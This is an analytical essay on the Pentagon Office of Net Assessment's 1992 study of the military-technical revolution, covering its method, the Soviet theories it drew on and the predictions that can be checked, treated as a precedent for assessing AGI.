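# The 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution as a test case for assessing AGI

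## Net assessment, the military-technical revolution and AGI

In July 1992 the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office, circulated a study of how war might change over the next several decades. Its author, Andrew Krepinevich, was an Army lieutenant colonel and a military assistant to Andrew Marshall, the office's director. Krepinevich argued that precision weapons, sensors and information technology had started a "military-technical revolution", a term he took from Soviet writings, and that the US armed services would need to change profoundly to make full use of it.

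The 1992 assessment is ONA's best-known study, and admirers often cite it as proof that a small office can see a technological shift before the military services act on it. In his foreword to the 2002 edition (Krepinevich, *The Military-Technical Revolution*), Marshall wrote that it had "held up well over time", but he was judging his own office's work and did not say which parts had held up. Those details matter for assessing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. If a dozen or so people foresaw one technological shift in warfare, a similar group might foresee another, but the precedent is worth much less if they mostly repeated what others already believed or got the details wrong.

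### What a net assessment is

A net assessment compares rival sides' military strengths, weaknesses and trends to diagnose a competition, not to prescribe a policy. Bracken (2006), a Yale professor who had worked with the method's practitioners for years, writes in the guide *Net Assessment* that "net" has the same sense as in net profit. Just as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, a net assessor sets what one side can do against what the other can do in a single analysis.

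That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were estimating how much damage Soviet nuclear bombers could do to the United States. Few of the bombers could have crossed the Arctic, because their engines were so unreliable. Very few people in American intelligence knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The RAND studies therefore overstated Soviet strength, and, according to Bracken, their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

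Central Europe, where NATO faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, is a fuller example of net assessment. Raw numbers were easy to find. In the mid-1970s Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* listed about 850,000 Pact troops against 750,000 for NATO, 4,300 tactical aircraft against 1,890, and some 19,000 tanks against 6,500. The CIA (1976) put the Pact's lead in ground manpower at about 20 percent. These figures alone suggested that NATO was in serious trouble.

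Marshall had warned against relying on force counts alone as early as 1966, when he worked at RAND. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes his example, the German victory over France and Britain in 1940, which was nothing like a stalemate even though the two sides had comparable forces. A net assessor therefore treats the count as one piece of evidence among several. Skypek names four "pillars" of the method. Trends, in the European case, would include how fast each alliance was buying tanks and antitank missiles and how its spending was changing. Doctrine is how each army planned to use its forces. Asymmetries are areas where one side had an advantage. Scenarios, often war games with one team playing the adversary, test how the balance might look 20 to 25 years on.

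Net assessment deliberately covers a long period, because officials who follow the news, or who expect to leave with the current administration, tend to miss gradual change. Bracken points out that China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although its forces changed little from one year to the next.

A net assessment gives the secretary of defense a diagnosis. Marshall wrote in 1973 that net assessors should offer "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions", and that they should answer whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what causes it. In Central Europe, assessors would tell a secretary whether the Pact's lead in tanks mattered and whether it was growing, but they would not tell him to buy antitank missiles. In Bracken's account, choosing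 a strategy is the policymaker's job.

Diagnoses can be wrong, and this one was disputed for a long time. In the late 1980s Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who had served in ONA, disagreed with scholars who thought NATO could hold its own in Europe. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* questions whether Cohen had the stronger case, and argues that the easy American victory over Iraq's army in 1991 fits the optimists' view. Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the Warsaw Pact, so the war is less conclusive than the article suggests. But the dispute does show that net assessment depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

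### The office and its size

ONA grew out of President Nixon's dissatisfaction with the intelligence agencies' reporting on Soviet forces. In November 1971 he created a Net Assessment Group to assist Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and Marshall came from RAND to lead it. A Pentagon directive established the post of director of net assessment that December, but the office did not start until October 1973, when Marshall took the post under James Schlesinger, the new secretary of defense and an old RAND colleague. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Thomas Moorer, had objected that civilians should not assess military matters. Marshall stayed until 2015, and Jim Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, succeeded him.

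The office worked for the secretary and deputy secretary of defense and sent its findings directly to them. In DoD OIG (2022), the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the office had 14 full-time staff, ten of them civilians and one from each service, and a fiscal year 2020 budget of $18.06 million for operations and $3.19 million for research and development. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) puts the Pentagon's total spending at about $850 billion a year, which is roughly 40,000 times the office's 2020 budget.

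With so few people, ONA bought most of its research. Between March 2016 and November 2020, its own staff produced 71 papers and assessments, and outside contractors produced at least 303. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) covers 92 contracts worth $35.4 million from fiscal year 2016 to early fiscal year 2021. The auditors found that contract files were incomplete, staff had improperly approved $9.8 million in invoices, and ONA may not have received all the work it paid for.

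ONA's products ranged from two-page memos to full net assessments, which could look 30 years ahead and take six to eight years to finish. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that, by the director's own account in 2018, the office had not produced a full net assessment since 2007 (Grassley, 2022, *Office of Net Assessment*). The inspector general's evaluators disagreed, having found four products labelled "net assessment" among the 29 recent ones they reviewed. Their finding contradicts the claim that ONA had stopped writing full assessments, but it also suggests that these had become a small part of its work.

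The same evaluators found that ONA had no written procedure for choosing, producing or checking its internal work. The director declined to write one, saying that more elaborate regulations do not produce good intellectual work. He may have been right, but it means nobody can treat "the ONA method" as a fixed procedure with a track record. Judging the method requires looking at how particular assessments turned out.

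ONA's influence depended on who was secretary of defense. Skypek's interviews suggest that Harold Brown, who served under Carter, and Donald Rumsfeld listened to the office most, and that Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen listened least. Under Brown, ONA findings went to the White House and into Presidential Directive 59, which called for more limited options in a nuclear war. Admirers make larger claims. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS written after Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, credits ONA with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades.

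### Precision strike and the change of name

Precision strike is attack with guided weapons that hit a chosen target, often from long range. Guided munitions were used in the Vietnam War. On their own, they are just better bombs and missiles, but Soviet theorists expected a larger change from joining them to other equipment in what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex.

In such a system, an airborne radar picks out vehicles moving far behind the front. Computers pass their positions to a headquarters and on to a launcher, which fires a missile carrying smaller guided munitions that attack the vehicles. The gain comes from the speed of the whole chain rather than from any single part, because a column of tanks is safe if it has moved on by the time the missile arrives. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such developments would raise the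 destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. He is quoted in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* from CSBA, the think tank that also published the 1992 assessment. ONA was already following the subject by 1984. Gershwin and Walker's *New Technology for Land Warfare*, a secret comparison of Soviet and American work on precision weapons and automation, was prepared by RAND for ONA's director in October 1980.

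Krepinevich defines a military-technical revolution (MTR) as a fundamental change in the character of war that happens when militaries build new technologies into their systems and combine them with new operational concepts and new organizations. An operational concept describes how forces will fight with given equipment. The usual example is the German blitzkrieg of 1940. Other armies also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the Germans had worked out how to use them.

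Many readers saw the word "technical" and wrongly took the revolution to be mainly, or only, a matter of technology. After a second and fuller assessment in July 1993, the name therefore changed to "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), which was also a Soviet phrase. Both names refer to the same thing. The definition sets a demanding standard for checking the prediction. Better missiles are not enough, because armed forces must also have changed how they fight and organize themselves.

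### Five points of judgment

Krepinevich's study had four objectives: to clarify what an MTR is and judge whether one was under way and what its nature was; to estimate how far it had gone; to outline the future competition and who might take part in it; and to raise some management issues that senior officials would face. Those objectives lead to five questions that can be checked against later evidence: whether a fundamental change was coming, when it would come, what form it would take, who the rivals would be, and whether the warning altered decisions.

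A study can do well on some of these and badly on others. The easiest prediction to get right is that change was coming, and in this case it was also the least original, since Soviet theorists had been discussing it since the mid-1970s. Timing is hard to score because Krepinevich wrote of a transition lasting decades, and such a forecast can't be shown to be wrong for a long time. The form of the change and the identity of the rivals are riskier to predict but more useful to know, because a defense secretary deciding what to buy needs some idea of which weapons will matter and who the opponents will be.

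It is hardest to establish whether the warning changed decisions, partly because ONA did not tell anyone what to decide. The covering memo with the original, Krepinevich (1992), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, offers four management issues "for your consideration" and proposes a meeting. The recipient may have had other reasons for anything he then did, and the diagnosis could have been correct even if he did nothing. Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, told Skypek that Marshall's influence was often indirect and "hard to nail down". That is plausible, but it is also a convenient claim for the office's reputation.

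Bracken would probably object to this kind of scoring. He argues that large organizations fail more often because they have no estimate than because they have a wrong one, and that net assessment is valuable because it studies what everyone else neglects. His argument has some merit, and it suggests that the 1992 assessment should be compared with whatever the services were assuming at the time rather than with a perfect forecast. It does not excuse a vague forecast, since officials can do little with one.

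Anyone assessing AGI has to answer the same five questions. The task is harder because people define AGI differently, and those with less demanding definitions will expect it sooner. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

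The two most important differences from 1992 are the speed of change and the source of the technology. Krepinevich expected a transition over decades, while AI changes from month to month. By Marshall's account, the American military had itself initiated the changes that the Soviet theorists were writing about, but the most capable AI models come from frontier labs, which are private companies.

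## What the 1992 assessment said and how it was made

### How ONA produced it

Marshall had expected a major change in warfare for years before he commissioned the 1992 assessment. In the mid-1980s he and Charles Wolf co-chaired a working group for a commission on long-term strategy, and they advised military planners to watch for three changes over the next twenty years, including a major change in how wars are fought. Krepinevich was therefore testing an idea his boss already believed. Marshall acknowledges this in the foreword, where he says he wanted to decide more clearly "if we really believed" that the Soviet theorists were correct.

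The talks that led to the study began during the build-up to the Gulf War. On December 19, 1990, Marshall told a meeting that he wanted to go beyond comparing Cold War forces, although the Soviet Union still existed. Two days later he asked Krepinevich, who had recently joined the office, to think about how military competition itself might change. They met again on January 24, 1991, early in the air war against Iraq, and discussed how they would recognize a new kind of blitzkrieg. Marshall pointed out that such changes had usually taken armed forces by surprise.

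The work formally started on August 1, 1991, when Marshall proposed the idea to a small group of advisers. He was not sure such an assessment was possible. His doubt is understandable, because ONA had spent nearly two decades comparing American and Soviet forces, and there are no tanks or aircraft to count in a future kind of war. The advisers also expected difficulties but thought the question was too important to ignore. Krepinevich led and wrote the study, finishing in less than a year, whereas a full net assessment could take six to eight years.

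Krepinevich met Marshall often, studied earlier changes in warfare, and chaired meetings of experts from the Defense Department and security studies. Marshall recalls that ONA formed many panels for this study rather than relying on one person or a small group. Marshall hoped the panels would produce a shared vocabulary for discussing future war as well as an answer. That was a sensible aim for an office trying to start a debate, but it makes the panels weaker as evidence, because people who learn a set of terms together are likely to end up agreeing. Krepinevich also does not name the panelists or record any dissent.

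Marshall sent the study to the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, and his deputy in July 1992. In his cover memo for Krepinevich's original, he reported "a surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution had begun, and said that Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, "had a major role in creating this consensus". That makes the consensus weaker evidence of a revolution, because experts who have just watched a lopsided victory won with guided bombs will readily agree that guided bombs are changing war.

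The memo also describes gaps in the work. The working groups had concentrated on a large war on land and in the air above it, and had thought much less about war at sea, war in space or long-range strategic attack. Marshall suspected that other people had done more thinking than the groups had found. He had only recently learned that the Navy had set up a new doctrine command and a separate organization for space and electronic warfare. Krepinevich wrote that he had found "little evidence" that the American defense establishment was preparing for large-scale innovation, or even considering it. The two new naval organizations suggest that ONA had an incomplete picture of what the services were doing, though they don't refute his judgment.

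The assessment used almost no secret intelligence because, as Marshall explains in the foreword, it was speculation about the future. The original was still classified, although nearly all its paragraphs are marked unclassified. When the Pentagon released a copy in 1997 to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Marshall himself decided what to withhold. He removed a passage on the limits of American sensors, the names of competing countries and much of the closing section on management, all of which appeared in the 2002 edition. ONA had no privileged view of the technology, which matters to anyone using the case as a precedent. If the office anticipated more than others did, it was by interpreting facts that were mostly available to them too.

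Readers in 1992 generally liked the study, which surprised Marshall and Krepinevich because the study strongly implied that the services would have to reform themselves. In August 1993, a month after the second assessment, Marshall wrote an eight-page memo on military revolutions. The historian Christopher Lawrence has republished the memo in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*. He quotes Marshall's view that the most important task for the next few years was "a more active search for insights" into long-term changes in doctrine, operational concepts and organization. Lawrence calls the memo nominally the start of the revolution in military affairs (RMA), but says he has always believed in an evolution instead. The strategist Colin Gray says the idea had entered public debate by 1993.

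### The four elements and the stage reached by 1992

Krepinevich broke a military-technical revolution into four elements: technological change, the evolution of military systems, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. He thought all four together might raise military capabilities by "an order of magnitude or more" over similar forces of the previous 10 to 20 years.

A tenfold gain would be hard to verify because there is no agreed unit of military effectiveness, and Krepinevich himself thought that a revolution changes how people define and measure it. A fleet of battleships might score well on weight of gunfire and still lose to aircraft carriers, whose guns hardly matter.

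He also held that the size of a change makes it revolutionary, not its speed, so a revolution can take decades. This makes revolutions hard to count. In the 1992 text he counted at least two in the twentieth century and probably two in the nineteenth. Soon afterwards, in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, he counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century. The longer period accounts for some of the increase, but a category this loosely defined is also easier to apply to the present than a strict one.

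Krepinevich dated each element of the revolution then under way. The technology began with the transistor, around the 1950s. Military systems followed in the 1960s and early 1970s, with reliable missiles, a network of military satellites and the guided munitions used in the Vietnam War. New ways of operating appeared, at least in part, in the 1991 Gulf War, which may have been the first appearance of the reconnaissance-strike complex described in Soviet theory. Organizational change had hardly started, and he expected it to be the hardest part.

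Krepinevich concluded that the revolution was in its early stages and could run for "another one or two decades". His case against those who thought the victory over Iraq left little to gain is one of the better-argued parts of the study. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems, and even then they used only a fraction of what those systems could do. Commanders received floods of irrelevant information, while useful information did not reach the people fighting. Tons of maps went to the war zone, yet some commanders worked from rough grids sketched on paper. The Iraqis had also missed many simple ways of interfering, which later opponents would not miss. He compared the moment to the early 1920s, when tanks and aircraft existed but few people knew how best to use them.

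### Information, munitions and simulation

Three areas of technology were driving the change. The most important was the growing ability to gather, process and pass on information, especially about targets. Krepinevich expected each side to try to open an "information gap" by learning where the enemy's forces were while hiding its own. A side with a large enough lead would have "information dominance", and he thought winning it could be the decisive operation in a future war.

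Information would also help planners choose targets. Krepinevich wanted them to use peacetime to build a profile of how an opponent's government, economy and armed forces worked, and to calculate how many parts of each they would have to destroy to stop it functioning. The targets might include a leader, a power grid or a command post. He conceded this was "easier said than done". The United States had just discovered how little it knew about Iraq's Scud missiles and nuclear facilities, and its commanders had struggled to tell which targets they had destroyed.

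Long-range precision munitions were the most mature of the three technologies. In earlier campaigns, an army broke through the front, beat the forces behind it and only then reached whatever the enemy valued most. Krepinevich thought that a force with enough accurate weapons and good intelligence could attack targets across the whole theater at once and disable the enemy without first defeating most of its army.

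Later accounts of the assessment tend to leave out simulation. CSBA, for instance, says the hypothesis under test was about precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command, which were the Soviet theorists' concerns. Krepinevich gave simulation as much space as the other two technologies. He used the term broadly, to cover flight simulators, the computer-aided design of weapons, and SIMNET, a Pentagon network that let crews in different places fight each other on screens. Large exercises were expensive and training grounds were limited, so forces could use simulations to practice working together, discard bad ideas cheaply and try out new organizations before creating them. He also warned that people could rig a simulation to give the answer they wanted, and had done so.

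### Hiders, finders and sunrise systems

Krepinevich used these technologies to picture war as a contest between "hiders" and "finders". A finder has the linked sensors and weapons of a reconnaissance-strike complex, and anything it can identify and track is at high risk of destruction, even hundreds of miles behind the front. A hider tries to escape notice with decoys, jamming, tunnels, concealment and constant movement. Every advanced force would be both at once, so he expected an endless cycle of countermeasures and responses to them.

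This contest determined which weapons would gain value. Krepinevich described these "sunrise systems" mainly by their traits. They would be smaller and stealthier than Cold War equipment, give up armor for mobility, and make more use of electronic warfare and deception. They would fire at targets beyond the crew's line of sight, use automation to save time, and depend on a network for much of their effect. Their designers would leave room for quick upgrades. A light truck firing guided missiles at coordinates sent by a drone would fit much of this description. Krepinevich also expected more weapons that disable a target without destroying it.

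Predictions about traits are harder to check than predictions about named weapons, because most new equipment will have a few of the traits. Krepinevich was more specific in places. He expected drones and cruise missiles to take over work from piloted aircraft, and thought new underwater vessels would probably be among the sunrise systems.

He also warned that if two equally advanced opponents depend on fragile information networks, whichever strikes first may blind the other. He therefore thought both might one day keep their forces on a "hair-trigger" posture, with automated systems ready to fire on little warning, because a more relaxed posture could invite attack. He expected advanced states to respond by building forces that could absorb a first strike and still hit back, as the nuclear powers had done.

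Krepinevich also thought commands would have to change. He suggested organizing forces around functions such as controlling space or the sea, rather than into separate services as the United States did. Companies had removed layers of management so that staff could get information directly, and he thought armed forces would need flatter hierarchies for the same reason. He expected resistance, because officers who controlled the flow of information to their subordinates would lose some power.

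### Four sunset systems

Krepinevich was most specific about what would decline. He named four types of equipment that would "likely become progressively less central to military operations", with a qualification for each.

Tanks and other heavily armored vehicles headed the list. A force with an information advantage loses some of it by moving within sight of the enemy, so Krepinevich expected ground armies to organize themselves around mobile long-range weapons, with armor screening them as cavalry once did. But he did not think tanks would become irrelevant. Armies would still have to take and hold ground, and some, such as the Israelis on the Golan Heights or the Americans in Korea, had no room to fight at long range. Enemies would also try to "hug" American forces to make long-range weapons of little use, which might make close combat "unavoidable, if not predominant". This last concession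 nearly cancels the prediction, because tanks would be central again if close combat predominated. Krepinevich could have claimed some foresight whether or not tanks declined.

He was more tentative about manned aircraft, writing only that it was "not clear" that future wars would require as much emphasis on them as there had been from 1940 to 1990. Drones and long-range missiles, perhaps joined by stealth aircraft based in the United States, might attack first and disable the enemy's defenses. More traditional piloted aircraft could then follow. He also imagined the Pentagon gradually retiring its Cold War fleet as new systems came in, but gave no date for the end of this transition.

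Krepinevich thought large surface ships were vulnerable because they are easy to detect. The role of aircraft carriers and their escorts might shrink substantially as missiles, drones and satellites took over missions that carrier aircraft performed. Warships, some of them traveling underwater, could become "barges" for long-range munitions. He hedged this forecast with "might" and "could", and it depends on the substitutes working, but it is still one of his boldest because so much of the Navy was built around carriers.

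He expected space to become much more important in war, which would make large, unprotected satellites attractive targets. Satellites would therefore have to become smaller, stealthier and more numerous, and the United States might need a way to launch replacements quickly. He placed this change in design beyond the medium term, the most distant date of the four.

Krepinevich did not want the United States to scrap the sunset systems on the list, because the country had no "peer competitor", meaning a state with the technology, the skill to integrate it and an active program to do so. Its existing weapons still outclassed those of likely opponents. A few advanced units could also open the way for older ones, as German armored divisions had in 1940, and a force that rushed to buy the newest equipment might have to replace it when the next wave of technology arrived. Given these good reasons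 for patience, the survival of tanks or carriers in large numbers does not by itself count against him, and the proper test is whether they became less central.

Elsewhere in the study he gave a second list, of defense "businesses" the United States might consider de-emphasizing. It repeats armor, large surface fleets and manned aircraft from the first list but replaces satellites with nuclear operations. He specified that de-emphasizing did not mean abandoning.

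### The competitors

Krepinevich sorted possible rivals into three categories by capability, regardless of whether they were hostile. Category I covered states with the people, money and technology to compete immediately if they chose to. He placed Germany and Japan in it, listed France and Russia as possible members, and considered the European Union the only organization likely to qualify.

States in Category II could buy some of the technology but could not yet compete on equal terms, though they might begin to matter in about ten years. China was "almost certainly" in this group, along with India and Israel, and perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. Britain was a possible member. France and Russia appear here as well, so Krepinevich had not decided where they belonged. Elsewhere he wrote that France, Russia and China might emerge as full competitors within twenty years.

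Ranking Germany and Japan above China was a reasonable description of capacity in 1992, when both were much richer and more advanced than China, though it looks like a mistake to a reader in the 2020s. Krepinevich also recognized that technologically advanced allies had little incentive to compete with the United States, and he thought Russia would lack the resources for perhaps a decade at least. The ranking was less useful for predicting whom the United States would face, because that also depends on intentions. Krepinevich proposed a list of warning indicators that intelligence agencies could watch to judge intentions, but he did not draw one up.

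Category III consisted of states with no hope of competing technically over the next twenty years. Like North Vietnam and Iran before them, they would try to make American advantages irrelevant, either by fighting in jungles or cities or by acquiring nuclear weapons.

Krepinevich thought the most formidable threat of the next 10 to 20 years would arguably come from a "streetfighter" state, a Third World country that combined unconventional methods with some modern equipment. It might own nuclear weapons, cruise missiles and chemical munitions and rent time on commercial satellites, and it would accept far more punishment than the United States would. It would prefer terrorism, subversion and insurgency, kept small and ambiguous enough to avoid an American military response. It would also appeal to the American public and drag out negotiations while it consolidated its gains.

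If war came anyway, the streetfighter would try to deny the United States the use of space, the air and the sea without controlling them itself. It might set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on both sides, because American forces depended on theirs far more. It could surround its targets with hostages or put military units beside chemical plants. If American troops occupied the country, they might face an insurgency with sanctuaries across the border.

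This is the most vivid part of the study and arguably the least typical, because it explains how a weaker side could frustrate the revolution described in the rest. Krepinevich called it "probably a worst-case scenario" and noted that it assumed a united population and a very capable leadership. The opponent it describes has so many features that several later opponents could resemble it in some respect, so a fair test should require more than one similarity.

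### Four management issues and no major change yet

The assessment ends with four issues for senior officials, and Krepinevich left nearly all of them open. The first was how to identify the right innovations. Most American thinking had been about a large war on land and in the air, and he asked how the Pentagon could encourage a broader search over the next two to three years.

Getting the services to adopt new ideas was a separate problem. British writers had described something like the blitzkrieg before the Germans did, but it was the Germans who were willing to reorganize their army around it. Krepinevich concluded from American cases that peacetime innovation needs senior officers who believe in it and can attract talented younger ones. Younger officers will not risk their careers unless somebody can protect and promote them. Civilian leaders rarely impose such changes, because they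 leave office too soon and have too much else to do. New methods would also have to cut across the services, which made it harder to persuade them.

The third issue was how the Pentagon bought weapons. Its system began with a detailed statement of what a weapon must do, a poor way to start when nobody yet knows how forces will fight. Krepinevich wanted officials to be able to buy moderate numbers of new systems for experiments, though he admitted, "We are not at all certain what should be done."

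The last issue was how much to share with allies. The United States could develop the new capabilities with them, lend them the results, or keep a lead over everyone. Sharing might win trust and discourage allies from competing, but it would also narrow the American advantage.

Before setting out these issues, Krepinevich wrote that the assessment "does not imply a need for major near term changes in defense policy", a point that admirers of the study seldom dwell on. He said the immediate priorities were to shrink the armed forces without demoralizing them and to prepare for regional conflicts. Officials should use the next few years to refine the assessment and think about goals, he advised. In his covering memo, Marshall likewise suggested turning to innovation and experiment in two or three years, once budgets had settled.

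The advice was consistent with the forecast, since a country with a large lead and decades to spare can take time to think. It may also help explain the friendly reception, because a general could praise a study that predicted the decline of his service's main weapon if it did not ask him to give up any of those weapons. Given this advice, unchanged budgets in 1993 or 1994 are not evidence that officials ignored ONA's assessment.

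By 1994 Marshall was more willing to accept trade-offs, and he came much closer to making a recommendation than the 1992 assessment had. William Perry, the new secretary of defense, had set up a steering group on the RMA and asked whether the Pentagon was right to cut the size of the force while protecting readiness and research. In a memo of May 2, 1994, published in part as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall replied that he would cut the force further if he had to, and even reduce the readiness of some of it, to free resources for long-term work. He complained that defense guidance concentrated on two regional wars against moderate-sized opponents and paid little attention to major rivals who might appear in 20 to 30 years.

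### A lengthening time horizon

Marshall and Krepinevich's expected date for the revolution changed over time. Krepinevich's estimates varied somewhat even within the 1992 text. He wrote of "several decades" in the introduction, of another one or two decades when placing the revolution in history, and of "perhaps 10-20 years, or longer" when discussing organizations.

In the 1994 memo, Marshall wrote that a revolution "may occur over the next 20 to 30 years" and that the next 10 to 20 would be a period of experiment. He was also less certain that it would happen at all, and now called the 1992 consensus "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one. A year later he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his office and others were investigating whether a revolution would transform warfare over the next 20 to 50 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995)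 quotes the testimony, in which Marshall described two main changes. Forces would mostly destroy opponents at a distance instead of closing with them, and early superiority in information might become as important as superiority in the air.

| Date | Statement | Period given | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Krepinevich's assessment | another 10 to 20 years | 2002 to 2012 |
| May 1994 | Marshall's memo | 20 to 30 years | 2014 to 2024 |
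| May 1995 | Marshall's Senate testimony | 20 to 50 years | 2015 to 2045 |

In under three years, the latest date had become 33 years later. Some of the change may come from wording, because Krepinevich estimated how much of a transition remained, while Marshall gave a period in which a revolution might take place. The 1992 estimate also included the words "or longer", which allow for the later figures. Even so, an official who read all three would have been less sure in 1995 than in 1992 about when to act.

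Air & Space Forces Magazine objected at the time that "revolution" was an awkward word for a trend that might take fifty years or more. Krepinevich defined revolutions by their size, so the word still fits. But his definition doesn't solve the problem with the forecast, which nobody could call late before 2045 if judged by the testimony. The fairest date to hold ONA to is the one in the assessment itself, because people cite that document.

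### Claims that can be checked

Much of the 1992 text consists of statements that something may or could happen, which later events can hardly contradict. The claims below are firmer, or at least name a weapon, country, date or outcome. They include Krepinevich's qualifications where these affect the meaning. Calendar years are counted from 1992.

1. The revolution was in its early stages in 1992, and the transition would probably last until some time between 2002 and 2012, or longer.
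2. Military capabilities might rise tenfold or more over those of similar forces from the previous 10 to 20 years.
3. Tanks and other heavy armor would move from a central to a supporting role, and ground forces would increasingly organize themselves around mobile weapons that fire beyond the line of sight.
4. Manned aircraft would become less central, with drones and long-range missiles taking over more of their missions.
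5. Aircraft carriers and other large surface warships would become less central, as missiles, drones and space systems replaced carrier aircraft in more missions.
6. In the long term, large and vulnerable satellites would give way to smaller and more numerous ones.
7. Advanced forces would link sensors to long-range weapons and attack targets throughout a theater at the same time, where earlier campaigns had worked through them in sequence.
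8. Germany and Japan already had the means to compete with the United States. China, India and Israel might begin to compete in significant ways by about 2002, and China might be a full competitor by about 2012.
9. Russia would lack the resources to compete until at least about 2002.
10. Between 1992 and 2012, the most formidable threat to the United States would arguably be a "streetfighter" state that combined modern weapons with terrorism, insurgency and propaganda.
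11. By 2002 to 2007, or perhaps sooner, an advanced power that had not moved beyond Cold War methods would be unlikely to defeat a well-armed regional opponent as quickly as the United States had beaten Iraq.
12. Organizational change would be the hardest part of the transition, and joint doctrine would progressively replace the doctrines of the separate services.
13. Advanced technologies of military interest would increasingly appear first in the commercial sector.

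## The Soviet writings and historical cases it relied on

Krepinevich was assessing a kind of war that nobody had yet fought in full. Apart from the Gulf War, his main evidence came from Soviet officers' writings about American weapons and from the history of earlier changes in warfare. Whether ONA deserves its reputation for foresight depends on how much that evidence could support and how much of the thinking was ONA's own.

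### What the Soviet theorists argued

Marshal Ogarkov led the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. According to a history from the Virginia Military Institute (2014), he promoted the idea in those years that the Soviet Union could fight a large conventional war with a reasonable chance of avoiding a global nuclear exchange. This gave him a reason to care about precision weapons, because keeping a war non-nuclear requires conventional weapons that can do some of what nuclear weapons do.

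The phrase "revolution in military affairs" predates 1982, the year Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Ogarkov with inventing it. *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* (Adamsky, 2010) reports that in 1974 the CIA translated a Soviet book with the phrase in its title. Ogarkov spoke for a large institution, with thousands of people in the General Staff and the Soviet military academies studying the nature of war. At ONA, about a dozen people did that job.

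In the 1992 assessment, Krepinevich summarizes what Soviet writers expected. The revolution would come in two stages, the first built on information technology and long-range precision weapons, the second on lasers, particle beams, robotics and high-powered microwaves. Quality would matter far more than quantity. The line between front and rear would disappear, leaving only "targets" and "non-targets" across an entire country. Conventional strikes could win a war outright, which nuclear weapons could not. Warning time would shrink so much that a defender who waited to be attacked might lose, and so might have to strike first.

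Much of the Soviet work reappears in Krepinevich's forecast, including simultaneous attack across a theater, the high value of information and the danger that both sides will want to shoot first. He warned that Americans had to "think through the MTR phenomenon ourselves" before deciding which Soviet premises to accept. His summary of the Soviet work contains nothing like the list of sunset systems or the ranking of competitors, so those seem to be ONA's additions. They are also the parts that later events can most easily contradict.

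### Assault Breaker on paper and in Soviet eyes

Assault Breaker alarmed the Soviet theorists more than any other American program. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it in 1978. NATO feared that if the Warsaw Pact broke through its front, fresh armored divisions would follow through the gap. Without nuclear weapons, NATO could attack those divisions only by flying piloted aircraft over enemy territory. Pentagon officials believed that Assault Breaker could destroy enough of the divisions' vehicles within a few hours to stop them.

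It was an early American design for what the Soviets called a reconnaissance-strike complex. Its airborne radar would track both the moving vehicles and the missile flying toward them, and send the missile corrected positions in flight. The missile would then release small munitions, each of which had to find a vehicle by itself.

Congress's auditors were much less sure that it would work. GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) reported that the radar under development had not been designed to tell tanks from less valuable vehicles, although Pentagon officials thought the system might need this ability to be worth its cost. The Air Force saw a medium to high risk that the radar would fail against jamming or in heavy ground clutter. An Army study called the planned test conditions "benign". The services' preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion covered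 only the two American corps in NATO and assumed five radars, but other Pentagon analyses suggested that the system would need many more.

Soviet theorists were worried about Assault Breaker when it existed mostly as a plan. The Pentagon never fielded the complete system, though work on its radar led to JSTARS, the surveillance aircraft that tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991. If the Soviets thought the whole system was close to deployment, they were wrong, but they correctly saw that its power would come from the connection between its parts.

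### Why the side that built it theorized it later

Adamsky found that American intelligence agencies had translated the main Soviet writings, including articles from a classified military journal, and that by the early 1980s CIA analysts could describe how a Soviet reconnaissance-strike force would work. They also understood that the Soviets had developed the concept out of concern about Assault Breaker. Yet in their forecast for the 1980s, they expected only gradual improvements in individual systems, not a combination of them that would revolutionize warfare in the foreseeable future.

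Adamsky treats this forecast as a failure of understanding that lasted nearly a decade. That is a little harsh, because the analysts were forecasting Soviet military power in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union did not transform its forces in that decade. Even in 1992, ONA put the revolution in its early stages. The analysts studied the writings for clues to what the Soviets would build, and their real omission was that they seldom asked whether the theory was also true of American forces.

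Adamsky attributes the omission to American strategic culture. He describes American officers and officials as practical people who break a problem into parts and look for a technical solution to each. They saw precision weapons as a better way to stop Soviet tanks, so they did not ask what else the weapons might change. Their institutions also made a broader view harder, because the services developed most new ideas separately and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had little capacity for long-term thought. The Joint Chiefs founded a professional journal only in 1993, while the Soviet General Staff had published one since the late 1920s. American officers also lacked a developed idea of the "operational level", the planning of whole campaigns, which falls between fighting single battles and setting national strategy. The Army did not officially adopt the term "operational art" until 1986.

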